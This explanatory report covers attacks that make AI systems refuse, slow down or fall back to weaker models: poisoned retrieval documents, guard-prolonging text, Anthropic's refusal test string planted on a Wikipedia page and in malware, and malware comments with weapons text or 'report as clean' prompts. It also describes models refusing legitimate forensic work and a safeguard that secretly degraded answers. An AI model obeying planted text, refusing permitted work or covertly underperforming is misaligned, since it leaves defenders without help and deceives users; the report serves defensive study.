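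Documents developed on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, blocked 83.3 per cent of questions on GPT-5.2, a large commercial model. This was slightly more than they blocked on Llama-3-8B itself. Li and colleagues developed documents on each of the nine models and tried them on all nine. Success rates ranged from 42.3 to 90.7 per cent, whereas the earlier jamming documents had never exceeded 19 per cent on a model they weren't made for.

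The defences did little, as these results for GPT-5.2 show:

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Screening retrieved text for prompt injection | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Reviewing each refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Screening new documents with a fake-news detector | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

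A perplexity check didn't help either, because the planted documents scored about the same as genuine ones. Reviewing refusals failed because the planted document contained a plausible justification for each refusal. Retrieving more documents, which had weakened the earlier attack, made this one more successful, perhaps because the planted document then had more chances to be retrieved. Some defences slightly raised the attack's success rate. Li and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove genuine documents and leave the planted one, so the model has even less evidence for an answer.

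These results fit the idea that similar safety training creates a shared weakness, but they don't prove it. The models may also share a simpler tendency to treat input text as true. A careful human assistant who found an official-looking notice that a matter was sealed might decline to discuss it too. The success rate also includes replies that merely stated that the model couldn't answer. Comparing the same models before and after safety training would help separate the two explanations.

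Whatever the cause, changing models may not help an operator. If the furniture shop switched its assistant to another company's model, the same review might still block the same question.

### Drawing a guard model into a long analysis

Planted text can also deny service even if no model classifies anything as dangerous. The attack in *From Shield to Target*, described earlier, prolongs a guard model's analysis. The agent can't act until the guard gives its verdict, so the attack delays the agent even if the guard approves the action.

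The attacker only needs to put text where an agent will read it. They can't query the guard privately, see its instructions or choose the user's task. They prepare the text on an open guard model and rely on other guards reacting similarly.

Earlier attempts to waste a model's computing time used distractions such as difficult puzzles. When the researchers tried six of these methods on a guard, its analysis grew by at most 20 per cent, because a guard inspects a puzzle rather than trying to solve it. Text that resembles the guard's own format is harder for it to ignore. Guards typically work through a list of risks and write a short assessment of each, so planted text that seems to extend the list gives them more to write.

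Measurements inside the model support this explanation. During a long analysis, the model gave 9.6 times as much weight to the headings it had already written as it did during a normal one, and its uncertainty about each next token halved, from 0.264 to 0.132 bits. It was mechanically filling in a form, so the extra output didn't make the check more careful.

The researchers measured the effect by dividing the length of the analysis under attack by its length for harmless text of the same size. They tested eight models on three sets of agent tasks. The ratios ranged from 13 for Kimi-K2.5 to 63 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The highest ratios for commercial models were 27.7 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 24.4 for GPT-4o mini and 23.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had instructed these general-purpose models to act as guards, so the figures don't measure the companies' own safety products.

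They then tried the attack on four complete agent systems:

- **A group of cooperating agents.** In the worst case, one check took 731 seconds, 148 times as long as normal. Other agents that shared the guard waited about two minutes each, and the group's output fell by 23.3 per cent.
- **A web-browsing agent.** Hidden text on a test shop's pages made the average check take 35 seconds instead of 1.3. The worst case, a checkout, took 131 times as long as normal.
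- **A coding agent.** Text in a project's introductory file increased the time spent on safety checks from an estimated two minutes per task to nearly an hour. The file stays in the project, so it would also slow down the next developer's agent.
- **An agent that operates a desktop computer.** Its guard produced about 18 times as much text, but only after the researchers forced it to keep writing beyond its normal stopping point.

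An outside attacker couldn't normally do what the researchers did in the desktop test. Developers had trained that guard to write a brief analysis and then stop, and this training alone made it resist planted text. The result is therefore more informative about a possible defence than about the attack.

The usual delay was also much shorter than the worst cases suggest. In the group of agents, text planted in a software tool's output made checks take about 10 times as long on average and 106 times as long at worst. The guard wrote 12 times as much text on average for healthcare tasks, but only 1.3 times as much for legal ones. On the web-browsing test, the same planted text slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 28, DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of 7 and Qwen3.5-9B by a factor of less than 3.

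The study considered three defences. The first, a filter for prompt injection, rated the planted texts as less than 0.1 per cent likely to be an attack, because they were fluent and looked like safety advice. The second was a more capable guard, which the researchers argued would do worse because it would follow the false format more closely. Their results on this are mixed, as DeepSeek-R1, which is built to reason at length, slowed down much less than GPT-4o mini. The third, a limit on the length or duration of each check, stops the waste of computing time, but the operator must then decide what to do with an action whose check is unfinished.

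### What happens when a check cannot finish

The web-browsing experiment tested both ways of handling a check that runs out of time. Without an attack, the agent completed five of ten shopping tasks. Under attack, with checks limited to 30 seconds, the outcome depended on which of the two was used.

When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks. When it failed open, the agent completed six, one more than without an attack, because the unfinished checks could no longer block harmless actions by mistake. But in one of those six tasks, the agent entered payment details and placed an order after ten of its safety checks had timed out. The same planted text forced a restriction under one rule and a downgrade under the other. Ten tasks are too few to measure the size of either effect, but they show that the choice of rule can change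 the result.

Cloud providers have to decide for their customers whether a request goes through when the safety filter fails. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service failed open, according to a version of its *Content filtering* documentation that covered GPT-4o and o1-preview. If the filter was down or couldn't finish in time, the request went through unfiltered. The reply carried the usual success code, with an error message in a separate field to indicate that the content had not been filtered.

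A developer who knew about that field could make the application fail closed by discarding unfiltered replies, but one who read only the model's answer wouldn't know the filter had been missing.

Google's equivalent filter, Model Armor, can behave the same way. According to Google documentation cited in *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide by Promptfoo, which makes AI-testing tools, the Vertex AI service may skip the filter and continue if the filter is unavailable, unreachable or has certain internal errors. Promptfoo warns that a normal answer therefore doesn't prove that the filter ran. Customers also have to turn on logging to see the filter's results, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

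The same filter can fail closed when it is used through other software. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many different models, blocks a request by default if Model Armor returns an error, though users can change this. It also blocks attachments that Model Armor can't scan, including any larger than about four megabytes. A furniture shop using LiteLLM with its default settings would therefore block a shopper's large but harmless photo of a broken shelf.

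Two shops could therefore use the same filter from the same company and respond in opposite ways when it failed. An outsider would find it hard to tell which rule a shop used.

None of this documentation shows that a stranger could cause such a failure on purpose. Microsoft described its filter as classifiers that sort text by category and severity. Such classifiers don't write an analysis first, so text that prolongs a guard model's analysis wouldn't slow them in the same way. An attacker might still try to overload them with requests, but large cloud services are built to handle heavy traffic.

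### What access the attacks need, and what that means for real products

The attacks differ greatly in what the attacker must already control. For each attack, the table gives results on a commercial model, but the studies measured different things and used models of different ages.

| Attack | What the attacker must change | How the attacker prepares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added string (Zhang and colleagues) | The victim's prompt template | Repeated queries to the target | GPT-4o rejected up to 15.5% of safe requests |
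| Poisoned fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | The training data and the template | A small set of false examples | GPT-4o rejected 12.5% of safe requests |
| Trial-and-error document (Shafran and colleagues) | One document in the collection | Repeated queries, using the victim's exact question | GPT-4o declined 1 of 10 questions |
| False restriction (Li and colleagues) | One document per question | A substitute system, with no queries to the target | GPT-5.2 declined 68.5% to 94.5% of questions |
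| Long analysis (*From Shield to Target*) | Text that an agent will read | An open guard model | Claude 3.5 Haiku's analysis grew 17- to 28-fold |

The two attacks that need the least access also worked best on commercial models. Both use fluent text that fits the model's existing task, so neither needs the model to follow an outsider's instruction. Progress against prompt injection has weakened the older attacks but protects less against a false fact or a longer checklist.

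The high success rates don't measure how likely the furniture shop is to suffer such an attack. Li and colleagues built their systems from public datasets and didn't add documents to any real search index. They tested ranking by relevance but not other barriers a live service may have, such as ranking documents by the reputation of their source, removing suspicious accounts or refusing new material from strangers. If the shop's assistant searched only manuals written by the shop's own staff, a competitor couldn't plant a document there.

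Commercial products can also have their own filters, which may refuse more requests than the tested model would. When Shafran and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro through Google's service, the service's sexual-content filter blocked a question about where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, even though no one had planted anything to trigger it.

The attacker must also predict what people will ask. Li and colleagues' documents usually still worked when the question was reworded, but each one targeted a single question. An attacker might find it worthwhile to block one well-known question about a company, but would need a great many documents to block everything a shop's customers might ask. Malware writers have an easier task, because an AI model that inspects their program has to read the text they put in it.

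## Refusals triggered in deployed systems

Malware writers usually have to guess what will make a model refuse, but until about May 2026 anyone could copy a working trigger for Anthropic's Claude models from the company's documentation. Anthropic had published the trigger to help developers test their programs.

### Anthropic's test string

Claude can stream an answer, sending it piece by piece as it writes. Separate safety classifiers check the stream and can cut it off partway. According to documentation Anthropic published in 2025, the developer's program then receives the text written so far and the stop reason "refusal". No explanation was included at that time, so the program had to detect the stop reason and notify the user itself.

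Developers need to test how their applications handle a refusal. Otherwise, a furniture shop's customer might see the assistant write "Hello" and then nothing. A request that breaks the rules is an unreliable test because a classifier might let it through. Anthropic therefore documented a string of characters that produced a refusal every time a developer sent it as a prompt.

The string also worked when someone other than the developer supplied it. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette wrote that it could reach the model through third-party content, a user form, or a group chat in which one member can write to the shared history. Frichette considered this a risk in how developers connected Claude to untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. Developers could filter the string out, but only if they knew about it.

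Anthropic's string was public, and nothing verified that it came from the developer who was supposed to send it. The downgrade marker in TLS 1.3 is also public, but the server signs it.

### Why one refusal led to more

A language model doesn't retain a conversation between requests, so the developer's program sends all the earlier messages again with each new one. Once a message contained the string, every later request that included that message contained it too, and Claude refused each one. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused message before continuing, and warned that they would otherwise get "continued refusals". It also charged them for any text Claude had written before the refusal.

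Suppose the furniture shop keeps one conversation for each order, which the customer, the shop's staff and the delivery company can all add to. A driver pastes the string into a delivery note. From then on, the assistant can't answer any question about that order, though it works normally for all others. This persistent restriction lasts until someone finds the note.

The shop could have its program delete the whole conversation after a refusal. The assistant would then work until it next read the note, but it would lose the new address and refund it had already agreed on with the customer.

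Frichette pointed out that a user could put the string in their own session to disable an automated compliance check that ran on Claude. An attacker could also use the string to find out whether a product used Claude, since only Claude reacted to it.

### The agent and the Wikipedia talk page

The most detailed account of someone using the string against another party's system comes from *The Refusal String Attack*, a March 2026 blog post signed by tom, an AI agent built on Claude. According to the post, someone left the string on tom's Wikipedia talk page, where others can leave an editor messages, with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". The agent ran on a schedule, and its session ended each time it fetched that page.

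The agent and its operator, Bryan, needed twelve hours to find the cause. The sessions ended without an error message, so the failure looked like a timeout, a usage limit or a bug. The first clue was policy violations in the logs. These suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden, so they removed its Wikipedia task, but the failures continued.

The string was probably still in the agent's saved history, because the eventual repair included clearing the history from earlier runs. Bryan also changed the program to replace the string before any text reached the model. The post further recommends fetching pages in a separate process from the agent's main reasoning, so that a bad page can stop only the fetching process.

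This is a single first-person account by a language model, which can produce a convincing story with wrong details, and the post includes no logs. The failure it describes does match Anthropic's documentation, including the refusals that continued after the agent stopped visiting the page. If the account is accurate, a stranger with a Wikipedia account and no technical skill disrupted one hobby-scale agent for at least half a day. The account isn't evidence that anyone has stopped a large commercial service this way.

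### The end of the test string

According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed its system by May 2026 so that the string no longer caused a refusal. That month's version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation no longer included the string.

The change removed the easiest trigger, but a real refusal still continues until the developer's program resets the conversation. Refusals have become easier to diagnose, though. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a response that names the category of the problem, such as cyber harm, and adds a one-sentence explanation. With that information, tom's operator might have started looking for planted text sooner.

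A program can still miss a refusal, because it arrives with the same success code as a normal answer, as the unfiltered replies from Microsoft's service did. Monitoring that counts errors won't detect it. When a developer submits requests as a batch, the results list a refused request as "succeeded". In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused session goes idle, and the main reason given for stopping can be the same as for a task that ended normally. Anthropic tells developers to check two fields, because a refusal may appear in only one of them.

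### Malware that carries forbidden text

Frichette also lists a malware sample that used the test string. Other malware writers have used ordinary language about forbidden topics, which Anthropic can't withdraw.

They do this because security teams increasingly give suspicious files to language models. A model can often work out what a program does even when the author has scrambled the code to defeat simpler scanners. The first attempts asked the model to judge the file harmless. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces them to FRUITSHELL, a malicious script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A two-line comment at the top told AI models that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, researchers at the security company Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts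 by at least four authors. In June 2025, Check Point Research described another sample that asked for a harmless verdict, which failed against the models the company tested.

Such a comment succeeds only if the model accepts a false statement about code it can read for itself. Triggering a refusal is easier, because the attacker only has to introduce a topic that the model or its classifier won't handle.

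In June 2026, attackers in a campaign called Hades tried to trigger refusals in AI malware scanners. They hid malware in software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public collections. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reported that most of the packages were for scientific and machine-learning work. According to a technical description quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, the main file begins with a long comment that combines fake system instructions with text about prohibited subjects, including nuclear and biological weapons. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text doesn't affect how the malware works. If a scanner gives the start of the file to a language model, the model may refuse before it reaches any code.

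The attackers seem to have tried several approaches at once. According to the security company ESET, researchers at another firm found a prompt in the same broader campaign that told the model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. In a separate case, a package repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would hit its limit on how much text it can read before it reached the malware.

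ESET found a similar comment in a script that UAC-0099, a group it considers aligned with Russia, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download MATCHBOIL, which installs further malware. The comment asked for help building a nuclear weapon, a technique ESET named GuardBreaker. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, published on 31 August 2026, reported that the group usually targets transport and energy companies and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

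The GuardBreaker comment is good evidence of intent, because it has no other plausible function. ESET concluded that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences. The group had also checked victims' computers for well-known analysis programs. But ESET did not report testing whether the comment stopped any scanner, and the group may have added it without much confidence that it would work, since a one-line comment takes so little effort.

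### How a refusal can hide malware

Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on the program that receives it. Suppose the furniture shop's programmers want to install a package that draws bookcases in three dimensions. Before installing anything, their script does the following:

1. It sends each file in the package to a language model and asks for a list of anything dangerous.
2. It counts the items on the list.
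3. It blocks the package if there is at least one item, and otherwise installs it.

The package contains malware and a comment about weapons, and the model refuses to list the dangerous items. Because the refusal contains no list, the script counts zero dangerous items and installs the package. The check fails open because the programmers didn't write a rule for refusals.

An automated scanner may treat a model's refusal as "nothing found", in which case the malware goes undetected. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, described this as the central weakness that such malware exploits. In a chat window, by contrast, the person who asked can see the refusal and try something else.

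The same problem can affect a whole series of checks. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives the example of an automated review in which a model reads a document and decides which checks to run on it. If the model stops at that point, no checks run and no evidence is collected, yet the record may look like that of a completed review. Olejnik recommends recording the review as "assessment incomplete", trying another method, and keeping documents separate so that a refusal on one doesn't stop the rest of the batch.

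The shop could instead block every package that the model refuses to read. That would keep this malware out, but an attacker could then get a popular, harmless package blocked by adding a paragraph about weapons to it. Every company with the same rule would reject the next update, even if it fixed a security flaw.

Sending refused files to a person avoids both problems but takes longer. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, warned that the delay may give an attacker who is already inside a network enough time to finish the attack. A package that hasn't been installed can wait more safely, so the delay would harm the shop's programmers less than a team responding to a break-in.

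The comment can also help expose the attack. A request for help with a nuclear weapon is out of place in a drawing package, and Cohen advises treating text that appears designed to manipulate a scanner as a warning sign. The sample Cohen examined had other suspicious features that a scanner could find without AI. For instance, the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run, but it launched a program as soon as someone installed it.

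### One malicious file in five models

Cohen, of the software-security company JFrog, also tested whether this kind of text stops real products. The test file came from a wave of malware that JFrog calls Shai-Hulud. Like the Hades files, it opened with text about weapons, followed by scrambled malicious code. The researchers gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them.

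| Model | How the researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every mode they tried, including the chatbot, the API and the coding agent Claude Code | Blocked |
| Gemini | API (the interface that other programs use) | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT | Not broken down by mode | Found the malware |
| DeepSeek | Not broken down by mode | Found the malware |
| Qwen | On the researchers' own computer | Found the malware |

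The models that finished their analysis reported both the planted text and the scrambled code. In some of the blocked cases, the researchers saw the model start to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before a refusal replaced everything it had written. The model could evidently recognise the malware, but the safety classifier blocked its answer.

Cohen concluded that the results depended on whether a guardrail was in front of the model, not on how capable the model was. Gemini's two results support this because they differed between interfaces. The other results are harder to interpret. ChatGPT, for example, may have had a guardrail that classified the same text as harmless in context.

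Putting the text first may not have mattered for most of these products, since a classifier that reads the whole file would react to the same text at the end. Cohen suggests that position matters for an agent that reads a file in order, because it may stop before it reaches any of the code.

This is the clearest evidence that text in real malware could stop widely used products from analysing it. But the researchers tested only one file, and Cohen doesn't give the model versions or say how many times they tried each model. The companies also adjust their classifiers often, so the same file might get different results today. A company that used only Claude in June 2026 and counted refusals as clean results could have installed this package, though the test doesn't show that Claude is worse than the others at analysing malware.

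### What the 35 per cent figure measures

Fetterman's October 2026 report for Cisco Talos covered a larger collection of 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All of them contained text meant to influence an AI model's analysis. The most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs.

That figure covers attempts to evade AI analysis in general, including false descriptions like the one in FRUITSHELL, so it is not the success rate of refusal triggers. It also applies to the best techniques, and the others did worse.

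An attack that succeeds 35 per cent of the time works poorly if the defender scans each file more than once. If the scans were independent, the attacker would get past three in a row only about 4 per cent of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). Refusals may not be independent, though. In Cohen's test, Claude's guardrail fired in every mode, so three scans with Claude might have produced three refusals. Scanning with models from different companies would probably help more, as ESET also recommends.

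Fetterman points out that the attacker has to leave the text in plain language for a model to read it, so a defender can always find it too. Searching for known phrases takes little compute and doesn't involve a model that could refuse. The search will be less precise when forbidden subjects have legitimate uses, as in a package for chemists that mentions nerve agents.

The number of samples is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because malware collections include experiments, tests and copies that never reached anyone. In August 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that only 12 of 405 malware samples with some link to AI had appeared on computers the company protects, though most of the 405 had nothing to do with refusals.

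Neither Cohen nor ESET identifies a victim who installed malware because an AI scanner had refused to read it. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, though, because if the scanner recorded its refusal as a clean result, investigators who later checked its records would see a clean result.

### Refusals that nobody planned

Security teams also get refusals when no one has planted anything to trigger them. In July 2026, someone broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Cisco Talos, Hugging Face's main cloud-based language model refused to analyse forensic data during the breach. Such data is likely to include traces of the intruder's commands and tools, which can look like a request for help with hacking.

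This refusal affected a company during a real attack, unlike the refusals that Campbell and colleagues measured among students in a competition. It also suggests that an intruder might benefit from refusals by accident, because leaving ordinary attack tools behind may slow down an AI investigator that the intruder doesn't know exists.

Bianco, who works for Talos, argues that this wastes one of the defenders' main advantages. An intruder has to avoid detection at every step, while the defenders only have to notice one step. If the model refuses to look at the evidence, they may miss the intrusion. Bianco wants each security team to set its own limits on its AI systems and to be able to lift particular safeguards temporarily with approval from someone authorized to give it. However, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account could lift them too.

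Using a higher reasoning setting may not prevent refusals. Bianco's newsletter summarises a Talos evaluation that tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work. Higher settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers.

Anthropic offers approved security professionals access with fewer restrictions, but warns that they may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks while doing permitted work. It prohibits requests with stated malicious intent at every level of access. The comment in the GuardBreaker script reads like such a request, although the attacker wrote it and the analyst only wants to know what the script does. Approved access will help with such a file only if the safeguards can distinguish the attacker's comment from the analyst's request.

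### Using triggers to keep AI systems away

Website owners have used the same technique to protect themselves. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving large amounts of AI-generated spam, added Anthropic's test string to every page of the blog. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of the pages, Claude's chat service paused the conversation and reported that its safety filters had flagged it. *of agents and refusals* (2026) describes adding the string to another personal website in February, after it had circulated online.

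The method was unreliable even while the string worked. Aphyr found that the string had to appear in a particular kind of formatting, and that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one, so a change could take days to have an effect. Aphyr showed that the string stopped Claude from reading the blog, but not that it reduced the spam. A spammer could use a different model or post comments without reading the page. The string also blocked harmless uses, such as asking Claude to summarise an article.

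One reader objected that publicising the trick would lead someone to build a tool that removed the string before Claude saw it. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted to keep the string secret should ask Anthropic to take it out of the documentation. A fixed string is indeed easy to delete, and Tom's operator protected the agent with a filter that did this.

AutoGuard, a research system from 2025, targets malicious AI agents with ordinary language instead of a fixed string. It adds text to a web page that agents read but human visitors don't see. The text is meant to trigger the agent's own safety training, so that it stops if someone has sent it to collect personal data or break into the site. Ideally, an agent with a harmless task would read the same text and carry on.

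This defence is technically similar to UAC-0099's attack in Ukraine, since both rely on a model refusing because of text that its user didn't write. It therefore has the same limits. It can't stop an agent whose model has no safety training, and an attacker who knows about the hidden text can filter it out. Developers may also weaken it when they try to protect users by teaching their models to ignore instructions in third-party content.

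The site owners who relied on the test string could not control how long it would work. When Anthropic disabled it, vandals could no longer use it to stop agents like tom, and Claude could read Aphyr's blog again.

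## Pushing requests onto a weaker model

A company can also hand a suspicious request to another model instead of refusing it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did this with some requests flagged by their safety classifiers. The user still gets an answer, which is usually better than a refusal, but anyone who can trigger the classifier can force the user onto a weaker model.

A model can be weaker because it is less capable or because it is less well guarded. Suppose the furniture shop's programmers ask a coding agent to rebuild the checkout page. If the agent switches to a less capable model, the new page may contain more mistakes. A less well guarded model might obey an instruction hidden in a file and send customers' details to a stranger. POODLE weakened only protection, since the shop's page looked the same over SSL 3.0.

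### From Fable to Opus

Anthropic offers its most powerful model in two forms. Approved organisations can use Mythos, and everyone else can use Fable, which is the same model with extra classifiers. When one of those classifiers flags a request, a model from Anthropic's less powerful Opus series can answer it instead.

This fallback mainly lowers the quality of responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the first versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Fable scored about as well as Mythos where the classifiers were not triggered, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they were. In cybersecurity, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits. There is less evidence that the fallback weakens protection. Anthropic found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 broadly comparable at resisting malicious attacks on agents, although Mythos 5 had the best result so far on one outside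 test of prompt injection.

Opus answers some requests that Fable's classifiers block. Anthropic accepts this because Opus can give less help to someone planning an attack, so a looser check on Opus need not be more dangerous than a strict one on Fable. This argument depends on the gap in ability, so Anthropic tightens the checks when the gap narrows. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's because it is more capable in biology than Opus 5, which doesn't have them.

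In Anthropic's apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the switch works like this:

1. Classifiers check every request for four subjects: offensive cybersecurity, biology that could serve both good and harmful ends, attempts to copy the model by extracting its reasoning, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models.
2. They check everything the model reads, including its memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Anthropic warns that text the user didn't type can therefore cause a block.
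3. If a classifier flags the request, Claude runs it again on an Opus model in the same conversation.
4. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
5. The conversation stays on Opus until it ends or the user switches back.

Switching back may not last, because a flagged request still in the conversation can cause another switch, as with the refusals that followed the test string. Anthropic suggests editing the message, which makes sense if the user wrote the flagged text. Editing is less likely to help if the text came from a web page Claude found in a search, because the next search may find the same page.

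Which model takes over depends on the subject and on the model the user started with:

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Building advanced language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model in the apps, none recommended for developers | Blocked | Blocked |

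Opus has safeguards of its own, so it may block the request too.

Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. They can then edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. The same planted text would therefore force a downgrade on a user with the default setting and a restriction on a user who had changed it. Someone in the middle of delicate programming work might reasonably prefer the pause, because it prevents a less capable model from continuing the work unattended.

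Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one underlying model in two forms, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. The rules above are for Fable 5 and 5.1, so details such as the choice of Opus model may differ in 5.2.

### How often the switch happens

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement at the June launch that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That average includes the many people who never mention biology or computer security. A biologist would have encountered far more fallbacks, because Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked.

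Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the classifier was designed to also catch many questions that were almost certainly harmless, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, used them to produce new training data and retrained it. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. People asking about their lab results should now see far fewer fallbacks, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them.

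In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

A narrower classifier also gives an attacker fewer ways to trigger it, since ordinary medical text no longer does. But narrowing reduces accidental false positives, and planted text that really is about a dangerous subject should still trigger the classifier, because it is designed to detect such text.

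### What changes for developers

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a request to Claude through the API is refused, the program receives the refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback to another model. The developer can let Anthropic choose that model or list up to three models to try in order.

Only a refusal by a safety classifier starts this fallback. If Fable is overloaded or has a server error, or if the customer has reached their usage limit, the program gets the error. An attacker therefore can't move a customer to Opus just by making Fable unavailable, the way the attacker in the café moved a browser to SSL 3.0 by breaking its connections.

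If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its limit, the program gets the original refusal. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant sends Fable 1,000 requests a minute, 2 per cent of which normally fall back to Opus, and the shop's limit for Opus is 50 requests a minute. Opus can easily handle the usual 20, but if a planted review raised the share to 10 per cent, 100 requests a minute would need Opus and half of them would end in refusals instead of answers from the weaker model. Anthropic advises developers to set the fallback model's limits according to the number of refusals they expect, but an estimate based on normal traffic would be too low during an attack.

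The switch also outlasts the request that caused it. Anthropic records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model if they have fallback turned on. This avoids sending Fable requests it would predictably refuse again, but it also makes the restriction persist for that conversation, though not for the whole account.

These later answers are easier to miss than the first. When Fable refuses and Opus takes over, the reply contains a marker where the models changed. There is no marker when a request goes straight to Opus, because no model has refused it. The reply still names the model that wrote it, and the usage record shows the fallback. A developer who counted only markers would record one downgraded answer in a conversation that might have twenty.

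When a request switches from Fable to Opus in the middle of an answer, Opus continues from Fable's text if the program displays text as it arrives. If the program waits for the complete answer, Opus starts again without seeing what Fable wrote. Developers also have to discard any unfinished instruction to a software tool, since it may be unusable.

When an agent delegates work to other agents, each one needs its own fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained at launch that only the agent that receives a refusal moves to Opus, while the others stay on Fable. This limits the damage from one bad file. But an agent without a fallback would stop when it received a refusal, and the others might carry on without its work.

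Unnoticed switches can also distort tests of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for its testing software, that a refusal without a fallback usually scores zero, the same as a genuine failure. With a fallback, the score may partly reflect Opus's answers. The software therefore records which model produced each answer, and testers can have it report an error whenever a model refuses. Without such records, a company comparing models before buying one might reject Fable because of answers that Opus wrote.

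### Why some refusals cost money

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. By September 2026 it charged for blocked requests about biology, building advanced language models, or extracting the model's reasoning, but still not for those in other categories, including cybersecurity.

Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone looking for a gap in a classifier may need to send thousands of slightly different requests, and free refusals would make that search cheap. Anthropic chose these three categories because it measured few false positives in them, so it would rarely charge people for harmless requests.

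That reasoning assumes that the person who pays also caused the refusal. When an attacker plants the text, the user pays for a refusal the attacker caused. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens. If the same billing rules apply to it, a blocked request with a 50,000-token conversation would cost 40 cents, and an agent that retried it 100 times would spend $40 without getting an answer. Even unbilled refusals count towards the customer's usage limits.

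If Opus then answers, the customer pays Opus's price for that answer. Anthropic usually gives a credit for the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model. It still charges for refusals that arrive partway through an answer, whatever the category.

### The safeguard that users could not see

One of Fable's safeguards originally worked without notifying users. The first version of the system card, published on 9 June 2026, described measures to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the card said the lower quality "will not be visible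 to the user".

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without similar safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some people to break that rule.

The secrecy angered many researchers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out that Anthropic's launch post promised to inform users about the other fallbacks but did not mention this safeguard. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the policy "appalling". Critics also worried about its effect on academic research. A researcher whose experiment failed would have had no way to tell whether the idea was bad or Claude had deliberately given poor help.

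Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that programs using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. The system card's changelog, dated 11 June, confirms that the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

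Anthropic also explained in the statement why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, which allowed Anthropic to launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

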